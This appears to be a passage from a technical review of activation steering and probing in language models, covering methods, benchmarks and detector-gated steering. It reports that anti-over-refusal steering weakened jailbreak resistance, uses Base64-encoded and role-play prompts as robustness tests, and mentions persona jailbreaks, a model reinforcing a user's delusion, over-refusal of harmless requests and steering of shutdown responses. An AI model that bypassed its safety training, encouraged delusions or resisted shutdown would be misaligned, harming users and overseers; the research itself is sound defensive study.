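A model's preference for a particular answer token, such as "A" over "B", may partly explain the reversals. Tan and colleagues, who had found a similar rate of reversals in 2024, traced some of them to this preference, which occurred even when the training data were balanced. They also found that the same behaviours were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat and in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. This suggests that the behaviour matters more than the model, although two models are too few to be sure.

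### Geometry that predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours respond well to steering. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.

Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with their average, (1, 0). If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.45. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it poorly describes what changes between the two answers to either question. Behaviours with higher agreement among their differences had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Braun also found that the vectors for these behaviours stabilised with fewer training questions.

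The other property is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering direction. The researchers projected the activations onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index d′, which is the distance between the means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. For example, if two bell-shaped distributions have means at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2 per cent of the activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31 per cent fall on the wrong side. Steering worked better for behaviours with a high d′.

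Both numbers come from activations that the developer needs for the vector anyway, so with little extra computation the developer can use them to identify behaviours that steering is unlikely to change. They rank behaviours but don't predict which prompts steering will fail on.

Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours because the model does not represent them along a single straight direction. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others that the thesis lists. The right strength may differ between prompts, so one value of α is too weak for some and too strong for others. The direction may also change with the topic or style of the conversation. These experiments all used multiple-choice questions and one model, released in 2023, so their results may not carry over exactly to long answers by newer models.

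### Methods that work on some models and fail on others

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether three published steering methods, none of them CAA, work beyond the few models on which their inventors tested them.

DoLa adds no vector. It uses the logit lens to compare the final layer's next-token probabilities with those at an earlier layer, and scores each plausible token x by

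log [q_final(x) / q_early(x)].

DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the true answer's probability should grow the most between an earlier layer and the final one. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 at the final layer and the right answer has 0.3. If their probabilities at the earlier layer were 0.3 and 0.05, their DoLa scores would be 0.29 and 1.79, and the right answer would score higher. If both were 0.01 at the earlier layer, the scores would be 3.69 and 3.40, and the wrong answer would still score higher.

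Da Silva and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until they rose at the same layer, so DoLa's comparison with earlier layers revealed little. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent, left Llama 3 8B at 32 per cent and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39 per cent. Only Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, of the ten models tested, improved on this measure. The original DoLa paper had also skipped a normalising step, and correcting this reduced Llama 7B's gain on another measure from 0.23 to 0.11.

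The other two methods compress examples of a task into a vector. A prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a new word. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the system adds it to the activation for a new word that comes without examples. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation for the new word. In the general formula

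h′ = αh + λv,

α is 1 for function vectors and 0 for task vectors.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, using 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the effect varied widely, and that many models showed no improvement and some got worse, even after extensive tuning. A method that works on one model may therefore not work on another, so developers have to test it again whenever they change models.

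### Fluency, general ability and stress tests

Every method in AxBench made the model follow instructions less well as the strength increased. At the earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell, presumably because the text had become too damaged to express anything. One explanation is that a large shift moves the activation outside the range that the later layers were trained on, so they process it badly. The damage can be small at moderate strengths. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA vectors with a strength of 1 or −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points.

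Many papers tune the steering strength for each test, which a deployed system couldn't do. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes one strength for each method in advance. To pass the benchmark's three gates, a method must control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve scores on general tests, and keep working when the prompt changes. The changes include role-play instructions, different templates, and questions encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

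None of the eight combinations of model and method in the refusal test passed the control gate. A method can fail this gate despite a large improvement, because the gate also sets minimum levels for the final score and for consistency across questions. Inference-time intervention, for example, raised the share of intended answers by Gemma 7B from 32 to 74 per cent. It also failed the gate for general ability on all four models, while CAA passed that gate on all four.

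The robustness gate is harder to interpret. It divides the average probability of the intended answer under the worst prompt change by the probability on ordinary prompts. When CAA was used to steer refusal, the worst change on every model was encoding the prompt in Base64.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept | Robustness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
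| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

All four models score near 0.5 on the Base64 questions, as they would by guessing between two options. Gemma passes mainly because its steered score was already low on ordinary questions. The models may be unable to read Base64, in which case the drop is weak evidence about steering. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions would show whether the encoding weakens the steering or the models can't read Base64, but the robustness score only compares the steered model's results on encoded and ordinary questions.

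The results for role-play and templates are more informative, since the models can read those prompts. The prompts raised some scores and lowered others. With CAA, a role-play instruction raised the refusal score of Llama 2 13B from 0.75 to 0.86, but lowered the score of Llama 2 7B on a hallucination test from 0.78 to 0.67. Ding and colleagues conclude that the effect of a vector depends heavily on the surrounding prompt.

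### A safety cost that ordinary tests miss

Steering can also weaken a behavior closely related to its target without much change in general test scores. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four open models, with two to eight billion parameters, to reduce these needless refusals. They then tested general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal when a user tries to bypass the model's safety training.

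Steering looked successful on the first two tests. With a difference-in-means vector, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92 per cent of borderline but harmless requests, up from 84 per cent. Fluency, knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that one method badly damaged a Qwen model. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, although they did so moderately less often in a few settings.

However, all four models became less resistant to misuse, even when the researchers built the vectors with examples of harmful requests that the model should keep refusing. One of their five methods was designed to preserve those refusals. It computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts from the first the part it shares with the second, and removes the remainder from the activations. If the direction for justified refusals is (1, 0) and the direction for needless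 ones is (3, 4), the remainder is (0, 4), which the method scales to (0, 1) before removing it. The loss of resistance was often smaller with this method, but it did not disappear.

Disguised harmful requests had activations closer to those of harmless requests, which Goyal and Daumé suggest is why a change that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised ones. Separating the two kinds of refusal on ordinary examples doesn't help if the separation fails on disguised ones. A developer who checked only for the intended improvement and for refusal of plainly harmful requests would have missed the problem.

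Their experiments cover one use of steering on fairly small models, and the loss of safety may not be inherent in the method. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that this loss can be separated from the intended effect and reduced. Another possible remedy is to steer only when a detector is triggered, which the next section covers.

### When steering is worth using

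Steering has some practical advantages. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off immediately or use different vectors for different customers of the same model. The developer can also adjust its strength gradually, which is difficult with a written instruction. Steering takes very little extra computation and no space in the prompt. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, adding a vector at one layer takes 2,880 additions per token. CAA also works alongside prompting and fine-tuning, so a developer can use it to make a small correction to a model that already behaves mostly as intended.

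In AxBench, fine-tuned models scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means vectors while learning from half as many examples, only the 72 positive ones for each concept. AxBench therefore gives little support for preferring to add a vector on the grounds that it needs less data than fine-tuning, as is often said.

Steering may work better for suppressing a narrow habit than for adding a topic. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in its code. No other method tested in that study gave a better balance between control and side effects. A written ban is less dependable if the model tends to stop following it, and users can sometimes get a model to ignore an instruction. Users can't remove a vector that the developer adds, although the role-play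 results show that their prompts can still change how strongly it affects the output.

Prompting is the sensible first choice for behaviour that is easy to describe, especially with larger models, which follow instructions better. Fine-tuning is better when the change is permanent and the developer can afford to train and test a new version. Anyone who uses a model only through a company's interface usually cannot steer it, because steering requires access to the activations.

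## Can a model be steered only when a signal calls for it?

If a system adds a refusal vector to every activation, it changes the answers to harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters declined to name two countries that use the euro when the vector was always on. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that vectors for other purposes raised the success rate of every type of jailbreak it tested.

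A developer can limit these costs by computing a score s first and steering only if it passes a threshold θ:

h′ = h + g(s)·αv, with g(s) = 1 if s > θ and g(s) = 0 otherwise.

Below the threshold, the model runs exactly as it would without steering.

### One vector to detect, another to steer

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v, which produces refusals, comes from ordinary instructions followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The researchers found the condition vector c, which detects harmful prompts, by comparing activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with those on harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset.

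The score is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the score is 0.6. The score is also 0.6 for h = (−3, 4), so it measures how closely h lies along the line through c, regardless of direction. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048. Once a prompt meets the condition, the system adds v at every later step.

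| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, unsteered | 88.4% | 3.0% |

The steered models refused about as selectively as Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training. But the harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so the condition vector may partly detect features of that dataset. Few of these general instructions resemble harmful requests, so false triggers were unlikely.

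CAST can also combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one topic, which might suit a health assistant. This worked even for kinds of request absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others.

### What missed and false triggers cost

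If the detector misses a harmful request, the model answers without steering. If it flags a harmless request, the answer has all the side effects of steering. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful. The unsteered model gives a harmful answer to half of these, and the steered model to a tenth. Steering also makes the model refuse 30 per cent of the harmless requests it is applied to.

| System | Harmful answers | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
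|---|---|---|
| No steering | 500 | 0 |
| Constant steering | 100 | 29,700 |
| Detector with 20% misses and 2% false triggers | 180 | 594 |
| Detector with 20% misses and 60% false triggers | 180 | 17,820 |

The first detector avoids 98 per cent of the wrongful refusals but leads to 80 more harmful answers. The second detector loses most of that benefit.

A false trigger rate of 60 per cent is plausible. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tested CAST's detector on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse, comparing harmful conversations with harmless ones on closely related subjects. The false positive rate averaged 60 per cent, ranging from 4 per cent for racist content to 96 per cent for online shopping scams. For the shopping scams, the AUROC was 0.94, so the detector ranked conversations well but had a badly placed threshold. For tax scams, the AUROC was 0.08, so the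 detector usually scored harmless conversations above harmful ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues developed a rival system, and they tested long conversations rather than the single prompts that Lee and colleagues used. Still, their results show how much the choice of harmless examples matters.

An average false trigger rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Suppose a detector triggers on every maths question but on no other harmless request. If maths questions make up 2 per cent of a service's traffic, the overall false trigger rate is only about 2 per cent, but all the wrongful refusals affect people with maths questions.

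The calculation above also assumes that steering works equally well on harmful requests the detector catches and on those it misses. But disguised requests like those in Goyal and Daumé's tests may defeat both the detector and the steering.

Several later methods adjust the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes two of them. AdaSteer sets the strength from an activation's position along directions for harmfulness and rejection. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that turns each activation into its own steering vector, constrained so that harmless activations produce a vector close to zero. If all harmless activations lay along (1, 0), for example, the transformation could multiply the refusal direction by the activation's second entry. It would then add nothing to (3, 0) and twice the refusal direction to (3, 2). The constraint protects only harmless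 activations that resemble the ones used to fit the transformation.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) steers the model only when a classifier detects that a prompt concerns shutting the model down. For those prompts, the system tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough and meets a condition on the output probabilities.

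### Rules that combine several detectors

A trigger can be more precise if it requires several things at once. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click a link. A developer then combines these elements in rules. The rule for phishing is

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to provide something OR personal information).

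Suppose two detectors each trigger on 5 per cent of harmless conversations and miss 10 per cent of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to trigger reduces false triggers to 0.25 per cent but raises misses to 19 per cent. Accepting a trigger from either one reduces misses to 1 per cent but raises false triggers to 9.75 per cent. If the same conversations confuse both detectors, these changes are smaller.

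On the nine kinds of misuse, the rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false positives. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had a false positive rate of 7 per cent. With detectors trained on English, the rules also caught 86 to 98 per cent of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, across four categories.

However, the rules triggered on 8.8 per cent of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and 0.8 per cent of those from another. This may be partly because an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, so longer conversations have more chances to satisfy a rule by accident. Some rules are also so broad that harmless text can satisfy them even if every detector works perfectly. For example, a newsletter with a "click here" link satisfies the phishing rule.

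A GAVEL rule can stop the model, replace its answer or steer it, but Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection. A false positive rate of 8.8 per cent would be too high for blocking conversations but might be acceptable for mild steering.

### Activation capping

Activation capping makes a false trigger less harmful by intervening only as much as necessary. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from drifting out of their usual role as helpful assistants. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers for each. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that were. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for ordinary assistant answers minus the average for the characters.

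A model's position along this axis stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Positions further from the assistant end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to the next question.

Capping sets a minimum τ for the projection of each activation onto the axis v:

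h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and τ = 3. The activation h = (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 1 below τ, so the method adds 1 × v. The result is (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is exactly 3. The activation (3.8, 3.4) has a projection of 5, which is already above τ, so it doesn't change. An activation whose projection is just below τ moves only slightly, whereas in CAST a prompt that barely passes the threshold receives the full vector.

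Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 answers, in and out of character. They applied the cap at eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some scores rose slightly.

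That is a good trade, but the protection is far from complete. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent reduction would leave success rates of about 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers also chose the layers and the cap using the same kinds of tests, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

They also replayed several conversations in which the unsteered model had behaved badly. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, it gave more measured answers and didn't reinforce the delusion.

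The 25th percentile is close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers. Capping therefore probably changes many activations in normal conversations too, and the stable test scores suggest that these small changes do little harm. But the range treated as normal depends on the data used to set the cap. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that caps set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary activations in another language lie below the English cap, the system will raise them even when nothing is wrong.

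### Choosing an intervention for each token

The methods so far control when or how strongly to steer along a direction chosen in advance. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small network to choose the direction. At each token, the network takes the activation at one layer as input and picks one of about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features to amplify. They train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer is correct or, on safety tasks, when a classifier labels the response acceptable. The system steers at every token, so the network doesn't control whether to steer.

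On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on MMLU rose from 52.1 to 55.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from correcting the answers' format. In a separate comparison, restricting the output to the letters A to D gave 55.19 per cent, compared with 55.55 for the trained network. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 41.5 to 49.1 per cent, but always amplifying the most active feature gave 48.0. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score, so the network may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier.

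The more useful result may be the log of which feature the system amplified at each token. Researchers can use it to compare two attempts at a problem and find the token where a different choice of feature led to a different answer. These choices are specific to a task. The network trained on MMLU lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems by 10 percentage points.

Cho and colleagues also tried adjusting the strength at each token. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 55.7 per cent to about 41 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for the unsteered model. They attribute the drop to the network having learned its choices for one fixed strength. Adding a signal that varies the strength after training can therefore make a steering system worse.

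### Predicting whether steering will work

Triggering steering correctly doesn't help if the steering vector fails on that prompt. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) tested whether internal signals can reveal such failures. Their first signal is the branching factor, e raised to the entropy of the next-token distribution. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A sharp fall can indicate that steering has left the model with few plausible continuations.

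A rise in the branching factor is ambiguous, because it could mean that new, relevant words have become likely or only that the distribution has become more random. The second signal helps to tell these apart:

D = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p′ ‖ q).

Here p and p′ are the token distributions the logit lens gives before and after steering, and q is the distribution it gives for the steering vector alone. Suppose q is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and steering changes p from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The divergence from q falls from 1.29 to 0.42, so D is 0.88, which means the output has moved towards the tokens the vector favours.

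The researchers steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London and weddings, and had language models rate each text for the concept and for coherence. A regression on the internal signals and the steering strength explained 47 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's ratings and 54 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Steering strength alone may account for some of this, since very weak and very strong steering both tend to fail. The signals also summarised the whole 30-token text, so this experiment does not show they can predict a failure before the model has written anything.

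*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses hidden states from the start of generation to predict whether steering will succeed. Its classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over the possible outcomes.) The predictions were accurate enough to find a nearly optimal steering strength with a small fraction of the usual computation.

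*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept's representation at each layer lines up with the model's output tokens. Across five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect steering could achieve. Because it assesses whole concepts instead of single outputs, a developer could use it to rule out unpromising concepts, but not to find the prompts on which a generally good vector fails.

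A system can also check an output after generating it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) runs the finished text through the model again without steering and projects its activations onto the line between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. For a preference for immediate rewards, steering had usually succeeded if the activation fell on one side of the midpoint and failed if it fell on the other. For a behaviour called "survival instinct", the activations of successful and failed outputs overlapped heavily. The check is therefore least reliable for behaviours with poorly separated activations, which Braun and colleagues also found hardest to steer.

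## Does a signal that predicts a behaviour also control it?

A direction in activation space can be related to a behaviour in three ways. It may carry information about the behaviour, so that a probe can predict it. Changing the activation along that direction may be enough to alter the behaviour. The model may also need the direction to produce the behaviour. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of the first relationship.

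### Three claims and their tests

Suppose an activation contains three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. All three are 2 when a question is about an unfamiliar name and 0 when the name is familiar. The later layers produce a refusal if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and they do not use x₃.

A probe on any one of these numbers predicts refusals perfectly. To test sufficiency, a researcher adds 2 to one number on a question about a familiar name. Raising x₁ causes a refusal, but raising x₃ doesn't. To test necessity, the researcher sets one number to 0 on a question about an unfamiliar name. Setting x₁ to 0 doesn't prevent the refusal, because x₂ is still 2. So x₁ is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. If the model refused only when both x₁ and x₂ were above 1, x₁ would be necessary but not sufficient.

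| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction carries information | Train a probe and test it on new data | It predicts the behaviour better than chance |
| Changing it is sufficient | Add the direction during generation | The behaviour changes more than with a random direction |
| The model needs it | Remove the direction | The behaviour weakens more than when a random direction is removed |

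Comparing steering with a random direction matters because any disturbance can change what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering the model OLMo away from a category labelled "social" lowered that category's frequency by about 24 percentage points at one strength. A random direction at the same strength lowered it by 6.6 points, so only about 18 points were specific to the chosen direction.

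Removing a direction can also give misleading results. Later layers may rebuild the missing signal from other information, so the behaviour persists even though the model normally uses the direction. Or the behaviour may change because the direction also carried other information the model uses.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that predicts factual errors can also correct them. They asked seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA and trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes used activations from just before the answer and from its first few tokens.

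To steer the model, they added a difference-in-means vector at one layer, at the last position before the answer, with six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and counted how many wrong answers became right. Their baseline for detection was the length-normalised probability of the answer.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
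| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because Qwen gave about 180 wrong answers, and if steering could correct even 2 per cent of them, there would be a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one correction. But a rate of exactly zero is also slightly odd, because Roy and colleagues found no corrections even when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which would normally produce a few right answers without any steering. They don't report how often steering changed the answers at all, so the vector may have had very little effect.

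It is also hard to correct facts with one vector, because the same vector has to work for every question and each question has a different answer. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't necessarily encode whether a particular answer should be Lisbon or Madrid, and steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. Steering might have made the model abstain, which would be useful, but the experiment counted only correct answers as successes.

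The detection results are less clear than the steering results. Output confidence beat the probes in every model with 410 million parameters or more. The gap for the largest Pythia model is 0.101 in the table but 0.157 in the abstract. Roy and colleagues conclude that probes detect errors in models above a billion parameters and that there is no reliable signal below 400 million. But the probe on GPT-2 Small, which is below 400 million, has a higher AUROC than the probes on the two largest models. Each probe's AUROC is also the best of five token positions, which inflates it.

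A probe can still flag a question before the model writes anything, which output confidence can't do. Before generation, the probes on the four largest models had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66. Roy and colleagues report that in two models the signal was significantly stronger at that point than four tokens later, and that one of these results survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. But with seven tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0071 to survive, and it was 0.012.

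These experiments rule out less than the paper's title suggests. Six of the seven models had no instruction training, and none had more than 7 billion parameters. Roy and colleagues tried steering at the final layer as well as the best probe layer, but not at several positions or layers at once. They also did not intervene on attention heads or sparse autoencoder features.

### Why inference-time intervention did better

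Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had already reported that steering made models more truthful. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. The best head's probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output z to

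z′ = z + ασθ

at every token of the answer. Here θ is the chosen direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength.

This raised the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The researchers also compared several directions on the original LLaMA, choosing the best strength for each.

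| Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Weights of the probe | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

Steering along a random direction had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the other gains did not come just from disturbing the activations. But steering along the probe's weights gave only about a third of the gain from steering along the difference in means.

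The reason may be that a probe gives extra weight to numbers that vary little. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 2 on one number, with a variance of 4, and by 0.2 on another, with a variance of 0.04. Each difference is one standard deviation, so both numbers separate the classes equally well. If they vary independently, the best weights for a probe are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.04 = 5. The cosine similarity between these weights and the difference in means, (2, 0.2), is only 0.20. Steering along the probe's weights would mostly change the second number, although the class means differ mostly in the first.

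This doesn't explain the failure in *Detection Without Correction*, because Roy and colleagues also used a difference in means. However, they intervened on one layer at one position, whereas the TruthfulQA intervention covered 48 heads at every token. The tasks also differ. On TruthfulQA, a model can often avoid repeating a misconception without recalling an obscure fact, and it can also decline to answer. On Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but the published scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent.

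Li and colleagues also applied the same directions to TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent. This doesn't directly contradict the later result, because LLaMA only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, while the models in the later study had to produce the answer themselves. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

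### Does a better probe find a more useful direction?

A working probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction will steer the model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two directions from the same layer and sparse autoencoder. The probes for both were equally accurate, but only one direction steered the model effectively. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways of turning a probe for correctness into a steering direction, including training the direction with reinforcement learning. None consistently improved the answers, though the evaluations were small.

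Removal experiments give similar results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict whether a model will give in to a user. In one model, the direction's validation score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing it had no effect. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect. In a third model, where the direction scored 0.778, removal reduced the rate at which the model gave in by 4.8 percentage points. Weak probes may therefore explain some steering failures, but three models are too few to establish a threshold score.

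A direction can affect some outputs and not others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a probe's truth direction from one layer, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing 16 sparse autoencoder features that both aligned with the probe and had a strong estimated influence on the output changed it on 12.1 per cent. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe changed it on only 6.8 per cent, and removing random features changed it on 0.7 per cent. The features most similar to a probe therefore do not necessarily have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

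A necessity test can show that a model needs a direction for good answers without showing that the direction causes bad ones. For the medical model in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering didn't correct the failures that a probe could detect, and the probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (−0.002). Erasing the direction still lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model did use something along it. The paper estimates that 88 per cent of the contrast behind the direction was shared with computation the model needs for the task, which would make the direction necessary for good answers.

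### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Steering a model towards abstention does not require supplying a fact it lacks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first measured the models' confidence without letting them abstain. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

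The study measured confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the model's probability for its chosen answer, after a correction fitted on separate questions. Verbal confidence is the model's own rating of its earlier answer, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". For GPT-4o, a 0.1 rise in calibrated confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. Question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs, was a much weaker predictor of abstaining.

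That is only a correlation, so the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they computed a margin, which is the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining. They made a steering vector by averaging the activations for 25 questions with a large margin and subtracting the average for 25 with a small one. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the vector or its negative to the model's activations on 500 new questions.

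Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The steering vector was at most 6 per cent as long as the activation. Such a small change is unlikely to have these opposite effects just by damaging the model, so this is strong evidence that steering along this direction is enough to change how often Gemma abstains.

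It is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The researchers built it from questions that offered abstaining as a fifth option, and the margin they used includes the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for that option. Building it from the first round of questions, which lacked that option, would be a cleaner test.

Kumaran and colleagues also estimated that 67.1 per cent of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26.2 per cent from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the 67.1 per cent is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the model chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so the confidence measure is very close to the decision itself. The experiment didn't remove the direction, so it doesn't show that Gemma needs the direction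 to abstain.

The activations predicted confidence much better than correctness. Just before the answer, they explained 39 per cent of the variance in verbal confidence and 58 per cent in calibrated confidence. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, while calibrated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of 0.62.

The steering vector controls how often Gemma answers but hardly improves its choice of which questions to answer, which limits how useful the steering would be in practice. Per 1,000 questions, Gemma gives 335 answers under the strongest low-confidence steering, of which 198 are right, and 930 under the strongest high-confidence steering, of which 499 are right. The 595 extra answers include 301 right and 294 wrong, so switching from high-confidence to low-confidence steering withholds about one correct answer for every wrong one.

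### Features for known and unknown names

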